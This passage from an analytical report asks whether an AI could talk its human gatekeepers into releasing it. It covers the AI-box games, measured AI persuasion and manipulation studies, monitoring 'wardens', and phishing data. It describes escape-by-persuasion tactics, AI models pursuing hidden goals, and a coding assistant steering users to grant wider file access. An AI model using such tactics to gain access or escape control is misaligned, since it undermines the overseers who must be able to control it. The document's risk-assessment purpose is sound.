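The rules deliberately favour the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list at the time that both sides should have a fair chance in ordinary role-play, but that it would be a valid result of this experiment if the AI player had no chance at all. He also made the gatekeeper the judge. The AI player wins only when the gatekeeper publicly announces the release, so the AI player can't claim a win that the gatekeeper disputes.

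### The reported games

Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games before he wrote most of the rules. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) announced both results, along with a protocol based on those games. The gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, stood to gain $10 and $20 respectively by refusing to release him, but both let him out.

People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could do the same to them. As *Shut up and do the impossible!* recounts, he checked that they could afford to lose the money, then played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. He has said only that he used no clever trick and did it "the hard way".

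The next well-documented run of games involved Tuxedage, a user of the online forum LessWrong, who lost as the AI in January 2013. That September, Tuxedage reported two wins, one as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Tuxedage played the AI in two more games within weeks and lost both.

| When | AI player | Gatekeeper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
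| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | Released |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Three people with thousands of dollars at stake | Released once, then refused twice |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | Another player | Refused |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Refused |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | Refused |
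| September 2013 | Tuxedage | An anonymous player | Refused |
| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | Released |

Tuxedage later reported another win as the AI and an overall record of three wins and three losses, which probably includes the game played as gatekeeper.

The two games Tuxedage lost in September 2013 are unusually informative because the players wrote down their expectations. Each gatekeeper paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 in total if they had let the AI out. Tuxedage estimated a 90% chance of winning one game and 85% the other, while the gatekeepers put Tuxedage's chances at 2% and under 1%. If Tuxedage's estimates had been right, the chance of losing both games would have been 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5%.

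Both gatekeepers said they had nearly given in, and they now thought Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% or 90% of the time, although Tuxedage had by then won one game out of four as the AI. They may have noticed something that the score doesn't capture. Tuxedage suggested instead that they were impressed because people who have paid $300 for an experience like to believe it was worth the money.

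Datawitch, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), describes a game against a housemate called Ra, with no money at stake. Datawitch had been certain of winning. The conversation lasted about four hours. Datawitch could have stopped with a win after the required two, but kept talking and lost.

Lesser-known AI players have failed less dramatically. Dorikka's *AI Box Log* contains the full conversation from a game in which a player called MileyCyrus did not get out. In *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, Double describes a plan to exploit the rule that the gatekeeper must read everything. Double falsely claimed to have written a program that would send two and a half hours of the most disgusting text on the internet and stop only when the gatekeeper released the AI. The gatekeeper, DaemonicSigil, replied "Acknowledged", and Double eventually forfeited.

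The largest set of games is also the hardest to use as evidence. Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* says that Yudkowsky and Corwin got out on many occasions but not all, which could mean a success rate anywhere from modest to very high.

### What the numbers allow

Yudkowsky won three of five games, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for his underlying win rate. He won one of three games with thousands of dollars at stake, for which the interval is about 1% to 91%. These are too few games to tell whether he would usually fail or nearly always succeed.

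The intervals probably make the data look more reliable than they are, because calculating them means treating the gatekeepers as a random sample of some population. All five were volunteers who had come across Yudkowsky's ideas and wanted to play.

The results of the five games are only weak evidence that money made the gatekeepers more stubborn. Yudkowsky won both low-stakes games and only one of the three high-stakes ones, but that could easily be luck. Three wins can be spread over five games in ten ways, and three of those include both low-stakes games, so the pattern would turn up 30% of the time even if money made no difference. The one gatekeeper who released him in a high-stakes game provides better evidence. This person later wrote that they had set out to be indifferent to the money because they wanted to see his methods, and that they doubted he could beat anyone with a real reason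 to win.

Some games also go unreported, probably more refusals than releases, because a gatekeeper who says no for two hours has little to write about. In the comments on Datawitch's account, one person mentioned having won as the gatekeeper without reporting it, and another recalled winning easily in about 2015. Suppose AI players win 10 games out of 100, and people write up every release but only one refusal in nine. Readers would see 10 releases and 10 refusals and think the AI wins half the time. Yudkowsky's web page still lists only his first two games, although he disclosed the two losses elsewhere in 2008.

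This bias can inflate the success rate enormously, but it cannot produce a win where there was none. The games are therefore better evidence that a gatekeeper can be talked round than of how often it happens.

### Some determined people do give in

The people Yudkowsky was arguing with had claimed that nothing anyone typed could make them open the box. One good counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and the games offer at least five. The AI players won those games with human intelligence and a few hours of typing, and without real bribes. Datawitch makes the same point in reply to a sceptical commenter, adding that a real gatekeeper might have to hold out indefinitely.

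The most obvious doubt is whether the games happened as the players say. Yudkowsky explained in 2002 that he kept the conversations secret so that readers could not look them over and decide that they would never have fallen for it. This is a reasonable concern, because an argument chosen for one person may look feeble to another. Ra added that the conversation contained personal things and would have gone differently if the players had expected an audience. But because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell a real change of mind from a private arrangement between the players.

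Fraud seems unlikely because several people, not all of whom knew one another, would have had to lie, most for little or no gain. Another forum user read the log of Tuxedage's win over SoundLogic and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Alexei did the same for the anonymous gatekeeper's game.

A more serious worry is that some gatekeepers had a reason to lose that exists only in a game. The AI player can drop the story and argue that people will take the dangers of AI more seriously if the gatekeeper announces a release. This is quite a good argument to a gatekeeper who already worries about AI, because giving in means losing only $10 and some pride, and no dangerous AI is released. Someone who accepts it has changed their mind under pressure, but we learn little from this about what they would do with a dangerous AI.

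The players' background adds to this worry, because people who already expect AIs to escape are a poor sample of those who might have to guard one. Before he had played, Alexei put the chance that a real superintelligence could beat him at 99%, and Datawitch had long believed the same. *AI-box experiment*, an unfriendly wiki article, says that Yudkowsky won against his followers and lost to outsiders, though that seems too neat a description of five people.

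On the other hand, the descriptions of the games do not sound much like a polite agreement to make a point. SoundLogic later thought that one tactic Tuxedage had held back would have worked and left SoundLogic upset for a long time. Datawitch lay face down on the desk after typing the words. Tuxedage advises AI players to write a script in advance, study the gatekeeper and look for whatever moves that particular person, and thinks novelists would be good at it. These are ordinary human methods, much like those used by interrogators, fraudsters and some manipulative spouses.

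The games support the claim that some people who have resolved to refuse will give in after a few hours of typed conversation. People who cite them tend to overlook what they imply about how much persuasion a catastrophe scenario needs. A human played the AI in every game, and if a human can sometimes persuade a forewarned gatekeeper, an AI in the same position would not always need near-irresistible persuasion. An AI limited to ordinary persuasion could not count on getting past a single guard, but it might still succeed.

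### Others do not

There is no evidence in these games that everyone would give in. Two of Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers refused to let him out, with a great deal of money at stake. One of them, Russell Wallace, said he took the question of release seriously throughout but was never close to agreeing. DaemonicSigil, who faced the disgust plan, guessed that it would work on about 15% of LessWrong's users and 20% of the general public, so by that estimate most people would withstand it.

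A defender of the strong view can rightly reply that these refusals do not refute near-irresistible persuasion, because a human who fails in two hours is a poor stand-in for a superintelligence. For the same reason, the games cannot support it either. To get from "a clever human persuaded three people out of five" to "a superintelligence could persuade anyone", we would need to know how success rises with intelligence, and every AI player so far has had roughly the same level of intelligence. Yudkowsky has wider reasons for his view, but the games add little to them.

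The refusals show that preparation helps. The anonymous gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage had read Tuxedage's published advice, used it to guess which tactics were coming, and misled Tuxedage for half the game. Both players thought the result might have been different without those hints. Under the usual rules, the AI player can largely decide what is true in the imagined world, for example that 150,000 people will die for every day the AI stays in its box. Alexei got the rules changed to give that power to the gatekeeper, who could then answer that nobody was dying. He believed afterwards that he would have lost under the original rules.

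Real guards would be better off than gatekeepers in the games because they could study transcripts of earlier attempts and check an AI's claims against the actual world. The games' secrecy makes them hard to evaluate, and it also helps the AI player, who can reuse an approach on someone who has never seen it. A superintelligence might well find approaches that appear in no transcript, but the games provide no evidence of how often those would work.

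In the comments on Datawitch's account, one person offered to play as the gatekeeper and stake $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000. At those stakes, an AI player with any chance of success above 1 in 11 would profit on average, and one who could win 85% of the time would expect to make more than $8,000 from a single game. The commenter predicted that nobody would accept. A lack of takers would be only weak evidence that no one can win that often, because the best-known AI players say that playing makes them miserable.

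### Relying on one human guard

A gatekeeper who is hard to persuade can still be unreliable. If opening the box could be catastrophic and couldn't be undone, even one failure in a hundred would be far too many. The games suggest a failure rate well above zero for volunteers who are alone and must keep talking. We don't know how far this applies to real confinement, because the game makes some things harder for the gatekeeper and others easier.

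The biggest artificial burden on the gatekeeper is the duty to stay in the conversation. A commenter on Double's account pointed out that a real gatekeeper who faced hours of disgusting text would turn away and ask someone to shut the AI down. Double, who had set out to win rather than to learn anything about safety, cheerfully agreed. Tuxedage's rules are stricter still. They forbid the gatekeeper to do anything else during the game or to answer every message with a single letter, whereas an employer could give guards the opposite instructions.

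A real gatekeeper could also sleep on the decision or ask a colleague, and SoundLogic's case suggests that this would matter a great deal. When forum users asked whether SoundLogic stood by the release, SoundLogic thought about it and said no, describing it as a phase of wanting to let the AI out rather than a momentary lapse. If the rules had required SoundLogic to confirm the release a week later, without talking to the AI in the meantime, Tuxedage would probably have stayed in the box.

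In Byzantine Laser's forum thread *The AI Box Experiment*, a user called Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's observation that prisoners must constantly argue for their release, yet very few get out that way. The explanation offered was that a prisoner faces a system in which disloyal guards can be punished and one person's decision is checked by another. Byzantine Laser suggested that the people who control an AI's connection to the outside world should have little or no contact with the AI. Another participant noted that prison psychologists, who talk to inmates all day, are not given the keys.

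The comparison with prisons is a good argument against relying on a single guard, and a fairly good one for confinement with several layers. But it is limited, because prisoners are about as clever as their guards and most have nothing to offer, whereas people want to use what a boxed AI produces. As Arenamontanus also pointed out, someone could free the AI just by running a program it wrote or building something it designed.

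The games don't count it as an escape when a gatekeeper lets the AI affect the outside world from inside the box, which makes confinement look safer than it is. One AI player who lost reported that the gatekeeper had behaved like a bureaucracy, sending every request off for approval and coming back with questions. Yet by the end the gatekeeper had agreed to give the AI the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and to release nanobots of its design into the atmosphere. The player still lost because the AI was in its box under Yudkowsky's rules.

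Time also favours the AI in real life. Datawitch asks what would happen to someone who had to guard the AI for eight hours every day. Suppose, for illustration, that a guard has a 1% chance of giving in on each shift, independently of other shifts. Over 250 shifts, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.99^250, or 92%. If instead half of all guards have a 2% chance per shift and the other half would never give in, the average is still 1%, but the chance of a release over the year is only about 50%. The second assumption is closer to the truth if refusing depends more on a guard's character than on whether they are having a good day, which we can't learn from games that last a few hours.

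Several commenters thought the exercise was out of date, because AI companies connect their models to the internet soon after building them. This is a fair criticism of the sealed box as a forecast, but companies still have people who read what a new model writes and decide whether it is safe to release. One commenter suspected that many of these people think they are immune to persuasion. Someone who has to approve a release on a deadline, with colleagues waiting, may be under more pressure than any gatekeeper in the games. But they can ask for help, and they don't have to let the model argue its case.

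### Games with an AI as the AI

Language models can now play the AI's part. In a recreation from October 2025, one copy of Anthropic's model Claude played a confined superintelligence called Alex, and another played a safety researcher talking to it. The second copy was suspicious of the set-up from its first turn. Since both players were models, the exercise provides no evidence about how well humans resist. No published game seems to have matched a language model against a person determined to refuse.

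Such a game would be easy to run and more informative than another game between forum users. Persuasion researchers already have better methods. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, registered their plans in advance and assigned people to persuaders at random. A similar box study could pay gatekeepers properly for holding out, let some of them leave or consult a partner, and make others wait a day before a release took effect. To get round the secrecy problem, one of Datawitch's commenters suggested that a trusted outsider read each log and report only a few facts, such as whether the gatekeeper took a bribe or gave in to publicise the dangers of AI.

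Playing more games would help as much as designing them better. If the AI got out in 20 of 200 games, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 6% to 15%. That is narrow enough to compare a guard who works alone with one who has to ask a colleague first.

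## How persuasive current AI models are when measured

There is no study of determined gatekeepers, so the best measurements of AI persuasion come from experiments in which models tried to change the minds of many thousands of ordinary people. In the hardest test against skilled humans, AI systems beat elite debaters. The details of that study matter for catastrophe scenarios because they suggest where the AI's advantage came from and how easily people could remove it.

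### AI against human experts

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals before and after a text chat of about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader. They could leave after two exchanges, and the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human.

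The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The debaters, for example, chose which proposals everyone would argue about, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Who they were | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 members of an online survey panel | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 |
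| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | Leading models from four companies | 13.9 |

The AI figure comes from the first two experiments. AI led the elite debaters by 6.0 points within the first experiment and by 4.6 points in an analysis that pooled all three, so the margin depends on the method.

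Even the best individual persuader, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI average. The human averages are therefore unlikely to conceal a few people who can match the AI, at least among debaters, fundraisers and members of the public. The researchers did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and they accept that such people might do better. Someone the listener already knows and trusts might also do better.

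As part of their coaching, debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

### Why the AI won

The AI usually replied in under a second with about 294 words, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

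Slowing the AI down also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. This is a correlation, so something else that accompanies making many claims may explain part of the effect. But the correlation is consistent with the slowdown result, and it also holds among the human persuaders alone.

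Participants were hardly any more likely to feel that a persuader had made things up when more of the persuader's claims were false. This is worrying for a gatekeeper who relies on their own ability to detect lies.

Current models kept none of their lead when they wrote at human length. This counts against the idea that AI persuades by finding words no human would think of, since even a weak version of that ability should have preserved some of the lead. Their advantage comes from knowing a huge number of facts and writing very fast. An administrator could probably remove much of it by asking for requests in two short paragraphs and taking an afternoon to check them.

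### What makes a model more persuasive

In an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to make models more persuasive. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK.

| Change | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's basic training | 1.6 |
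| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, with different further training by OpenAI | 3.5 |
| Training open models to choose their most persuasive replies | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |

The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a listener's view the most. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a far larger version of GPT-4o. It added much less to the leading commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were more alike.

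Information about the listener made the models only slightly more persuasive, which is some evidence against scenarios in which an AI studies one person closely. The researchers gave the models only a short statement of the person's views and, in some conditions, nine personal details such as age and political party. An AI that had read an administrator's email for a year would know far more. Still, if persuasion depended mainly on knowing the listener, even this little information should have helped more.

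One model made more false claims when told to use invented information than when given the usual instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. Fabrication is probably more useful to an AI when a decision depends on one particular document, such as an approval it could forge, than in a general argument about policy.

The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most effective model, instructions and training could shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who started out opposed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

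### Why a review of earlier studies found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. AI's 8.2-point lead over random laypeople in the later experiments would be very roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain why the results differ.

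The main reason is probably that the studies tested different models and formats. The review covered work available by May 2025, and five of its 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were old even then. In seven of the 12, participants read a single message and could not reply. An AI that is good at answering objections with many facts has little chance to do so in one 200-word message. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that the same model was 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a written message.

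The results in the review also varied widely, so the near-zero average combines comparisons AI won with ones it lost. When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for the model and the subject, AI did considerably worse relative to humans with single messages than in conversation. That supports the explanation only weakly, because the analysis fits five factors to 12 results. The review is a fair summary of older models writing short messages, but it provides little evidence about the models people use now.

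### From opinions to actions

Participants give up nothing when they move a slider to report an opinion, whereas a gatekeeper has to act. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

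Most of the AI's advantage over the canvassers came from donors giving more. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people in the UK to sign real petitions on a separate website with their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

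In the same experiments, the strategies that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures, which complicates the idea that AI persuades by volume. Of the eight strategies, relying on facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16 points. Helping people plan when and how to act, or building up from small commitments, got more people to sign.

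Limiting an AI to short messages may therefore do more to stop it from changing a gatekeeper's opinions than from influencing their actions. An administrator who is tired of outages may need only a friendly prompt, rather than 37 facts, to do today what they were already half inclined to do, and current models seem to be good at giving such prompts.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reports an experiment in which people discussed a possible £97 lottery prize with a chatbot and gave no more to charity as a result. This is poor evidence about an AI with an aim of its own, because the researchers had told the chatbot only to give advice, not to raise donations. When they asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its suggestions averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers'.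 The chatbot also endorsed what the person already planned in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The result shows that an AI can be trusted and still not change people's decisions when it mostly agrees with them.

Results also depend on the subject. In a study of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, Akbulut and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro pursue a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, investments and food supplements. They compared it with cards that gave one-sided information. The AI did better than the cards on policy and investments, and persuaded more people to stake part of a bonus on an investment strategy. It was much less effective on supplements, where it did worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had, unless it was instructed to manipulate.

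Those instructions increased the share of the AI's policy messages that contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to guilt or fear, from 8.8% to 30.3%. They did not make it significantly more successful on policy, although they helped on some measures for investments and supplements. So on policy at least, manipulation added little to what the AI could achieve by arguing one side. These tactics were rather crude, however, and a patient fraudster would not rely on them.

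### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

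The effect decayed more slowly in the 2025 study, where between 36% and 42% of it remained after one month. But both studies measured the lasting effect of a brief conversation with a stranger, after which people spent months hearing other things. An AI that someone talks to every day could repeat its case before the effect wore off.

The decay is a serious problem in scenarios where an AI needs a political movement to stay loyal for years. It hardly matters if the AI only needs an administrator to click "approve" once, because an administrator who later has second thoughts cannot undo what the AI has already done with its access.

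### How far from irresistible

The donation result shows that AI can be more persuasive than experts at getting people to give small amounts of money, as well as in typed arguments about policy. But none of these experiments found anything close to irresistible persuasion. Even in the petition experiment, where the effect was larger, talking to an AI produced only about one extra signature for every five people.

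A rough calculation shows how a shift of this size might affect the administrators who control an AI's access. Suppose their willingness to widen that access follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and they agree only if their willingness is at least 50 points above the average before persuasion. About 2% would agree without being persuaded. If an elite debater raised everyone's willingness by 8.3 points, about 5% would agree, and if an AI raised it by 13.9 points, about 7% would. An AI that needed one particular administrator would therefore probably fail, but an AI that could ask a hundred people without anyone reporting it could expect about seven to agree.

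The calculation assumes that persuasion moves everyone equally, which is probably wrong. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their view after every message from an AI. The participants fell into two groups of similar size. One moved by about 4 points on average. The other moved by about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partway back. If gatekeepers differ as much, knowing which ones to ask matters even more.

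### Closer to a gatekeeper's position

None of the experiments with human experts put anyone in the position of a real gatekeeper. Participants who gave in did not risk their jobs, break a promise to an employer or harm anyone. They had no warning about what the persuader was trying to get them to do, and they usually talked to it for minutes rather than months. Other work from 2026 is closer to a real gatekeeper's situation in some of these ways.

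In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 people in the UK talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide its goal. Without a label, the chatbot moved people by 12.6 points. A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated did not reduce the effect (13.1 points), presumably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. The effect fell to 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

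A shift of 6.3 points is still substantial for people who had just read that the chatbot would try to persuade them and hide that it was doing so. But they had no reason to resist except pride, and they had to stay for at least two exchanges. The researchers also chose issues on which AI had been fairly persuasive before. A trained guard with instructions to refuse would surely resist better, but nobody has measured by how much.

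The warning may have worked because it was specific. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI that flattered them. Banners warning about the flattery made the AI seem less objective but had limited effect on its influence. The tasks differ too much to compare the results directly, but a warning that an assistant is trying to win support for a policy is plausibly more useful than a warning that it tends to agree with people. A misaligned AI would not give the specific warning itself, so someone else would have to work out its goal.

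A warden, a second AI that watches a conversation, can sometimes protect people from manipulation. In *LLM Wardens*, 120 people each made four role-played decisions with an AI's help, and in two of the four the AI secretly tried to steer them towards a bad choice. It succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. People with a warden also followed good advice from honest assistants less often, by 8.6 percentage points.

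One of the four decisions resembles the administrator example. A coding assistant helping to build a website tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder, and the warden cut the assistant's success rate by 39 percentage points. The warden was an older and weaker model than the one it was watching. This is encouraging because people may one day need to supervise an AI more capable than any they trust.

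The 65.4% overstates the AI's power over people, since some participants would have made the bad choice without any steering. But it is much higher than one would expect from the policy experiments. A likely reason is that people had no settled view about which candidate to hire or which folder to share, and the AI was there to help them decide. Gatekeepers who face technical requests are often in the same position.

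A warden helps most against plans that need several decisions. If a plan needs three people to make a bad choice, and each decides independently, it succeeds 28% of the time without wardens (0.654³) and 3% of the time with them (0.304³). The protection would be weaker if the same story got past every warden, as it might if they were all copies of one model.

Only a few studies come close to testing decisions that require a large personal sacrifice. In the study by Moore and colleagues, some participants discussed real choices of their own with an AI, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, and the AI shifted their views. But the researchers measured only participants' views, not whether they acted on them.

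*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgement were still present about two weeks after people talked to a chatbot, though only 47 people took part in the follow-up. *Talk2AI* (2026) collects conversations in which people returned to the same topic with the same AI over four weeks. The topics were climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about mathematics. Four weeks is short compared with the year or more that an AI assistant might spend with one administrator.

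The largest gap in the evidence is whether AI models can persuade people to breach a duty, and experiments may never fill it. Researchers cannot ethically persuade a real guard to let a stranger into a data centre, so the best evidence has to come from past frauds.

### Whether persuasiveness will keep rising

The simplest extrapolation is from model size. In the 2025 study, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points. At that rate, going from 13.9 points to 50 would take about 23 tenfold increases, which is implausible. Size may matter even less than this, because among models that had been through their developers' full training, the larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

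Reading speed also limits the measured advantage. Going from about 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 points. If the pattern continued, the number of claims would have to triple again, to about 114, to gain another 4 points. That is one claim every seven seconds of a 14-minute conversation, and most people would stop reading long before that.

There is weak evidence of a plateau. The 2025 study estimated 15.9 points for the best possible combination of its methods, and the newer models in the 2026 experiments averaged 13.9, but the two studies used different issues and instructions. The scale also limits the results, since someone who already rates a policy at 80 can move up by only 20 points. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that there are hard psychological limits to persuasion, but their experiments could not show where those limits are.

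Training is another reason to expect slower progress, because an AI improves fastest when it can make millions of attempts and quickly find out which ones worked. The 56,283 conversations used to train a model to predict persuasive replies lasted about nine minutes each, or roughly 8,400 hours of people's time in total, and the gain was at most a few points. Feedback on lasting persuasion is even slower, since researchers would have to wait ten months to check whether people were still convinced by then.

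AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than in persuasion. A computer can check a formal proof without relying on human judgment, and an AI can try again immediately if the proof fails. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In persuasion, it leads good human debaters by a few points, and only when it can write more than they do.

Developers could try to speed up training by replacing people with simulated listeners. Moore and colleagues found that an ordinary language model is a poor substitute, partly because a naive persuader can convince it too easily. An AI trained against it might become very good at persuading language models without getting any better at persuading people. The same researchers built a simulated listener that tracks a set of connected beliefs, and an AI judge rated its behaviour about as human-like as that of real participants.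 If such simulations also predict what persuades real people, training could become much faster.

Companies also have hundreds of millions of users, whose conversations could provide far more feedback than any experiment. These conversations often show whether a user agrees with the chatbot, but less often whether the user followed its suggestion. An AI agent that asks for permissions is an exception, because it gets the administrator's answer immediately. Training on those answers could teach the agent to get approvals, even if no one intended to make it persuasive.

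Limits on how far AI can change people's opinions are therefore only moderate evidence about whether it could persuade gatekeepers. People may be close to the limit of how far 14 minutes of text can change their politics, while an AI could still get much better at timing a request or presenting it as routine. Still, the contrast with mathematics shows that AI's abilities have so far grown unevenly, which answers the objection that the dependence test's cap on persuasion is artificial. An AI that is far beyond any human at mathematics or programming, but only somewhat better at persuading people, looks quite possible.

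### How developers treat persuasion

OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it was dropping persuasion from the framework. An AI safety researcher then told Fortune (2025) that handling persuasion through usage rules seemed reasonable, partly because it is hard to evaluate before a model's release. Google DeepMind (2025) instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September, which Google DeepMind (2026) still called "exploratory" the following March. The April 2026 version of Google's framework keeps the threshold and adds lower warning levels for some dangers, including misalignment, but not for manipulation. The researcher's point about evaluation is weaker now that several teams have run large experiments, some on commercial models. But most of those experiments measure average changes of opinion, and a company worried about its own gatekeepers would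 learn more from repeating the home-folder test on its own staff.

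## How well ordinary gatekeepers resist ordinary manipulation

Many companies test their staff with simulated phishing emails, and criminals send real ones. The results of both are the best guide to how well an AI no more persuasive than a skilled fraudster would do against people with ordinary defences.

### Losses to fraud

People reported losing $20.877 billion to online crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), which summarises the FBI's annual figures. Fraud made up $17.7 billion of that. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts the number of fraud complaints at about 453,000, so the average loss was about $39,000. For investment scams it was about $118,000, and people do not hand over either amount in a moment of inattention.

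Most of this fraud probably involved no AI, and fraudsters were taking people's savings long before chatbots existed. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI recorded a link to AI in complaints worth $893 million, about 4% of the total. The bureau said the true figure could be higher, and victims often can't tell whether AI was used.

We can't tell from the losses how easily a person gives in, because nobody counts the failed attempts. The 453,000 complaints amount to one for every 750 people in a country of about 340 million. Many victims never complain, and the Consumer Federation of America puts the true losses at $148.2 billion, about seven times the reported sum, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That estimate seems to multiply every type of loss by roughly the same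 factor, so its accuracy depends on that factor. Even if there were seven times as many victims as complaints, fraudsters would have succeeded with only about one person in 100 that year.

Fraud victims also differ from gatekeepers. Americans over 60 lost about $7.7 billion, more than a third of the total, while a system administrator is usually younger and has had some security training. But the victims were guarding their own savings, which gave them a stronger reason to be careful than an administrator has when guarding somebody else's servers.

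### Tests on staff

Researchers can calculate a success rate from simulated attacks because the company knows how many messages it sent. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) covers more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. They received ten rounds of simulated phishing emails, which imitate attempts to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password.

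Some messages fooled fewer than 2% of the people who got them, and one fooled about 31%. After the first month, about 10% of employees had fallen for at least one message, and by the end more than half had. Employees who had received training failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who had not.

These figures probably exaggerate how easily someone could manipulate a gatekeeper. Clicking a link takes a second and hardly feels like a decision, whereas an administrator who widens an AI's access knows they are granting something. But a fraudster or an AI could answer questions and try again with a better story, which wasn't possible with these emails. Click rates also varied widely between messages, which suggests that asking for the right thing at the right time matters more than eloquence.

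Some people who see through a message also report it. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that about 20% of users reported simulated phishing, as did 11% of those who had clicked. If 50 people at one company got the same message and each had a 20% chance of reporting it, somebody almost certainly would. However, Verizon found that people who fall for such emails typically do so in under a minute, so the first victim may well act before the first report arrives.

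Reporting protects a company much better against an AI that needs dozens of helpers over several months than against one that needs a single password. It works only if somebody reads the reports and can cut off access quickly.

### Messages written by AI

Current AI models seem to be about as good at spear phishing as human experts. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers and counted how many clicked the link.

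| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular (a generic phishing message) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, which also researched the recipient | 54% |
| AI with some human help | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind a result of 54% could be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The trial was too small to show whether AI or the experts did better, but both did far better than a generic message. The volunteers had also joined a study that involved getting emails, which probably made them less wary than they would be at work.

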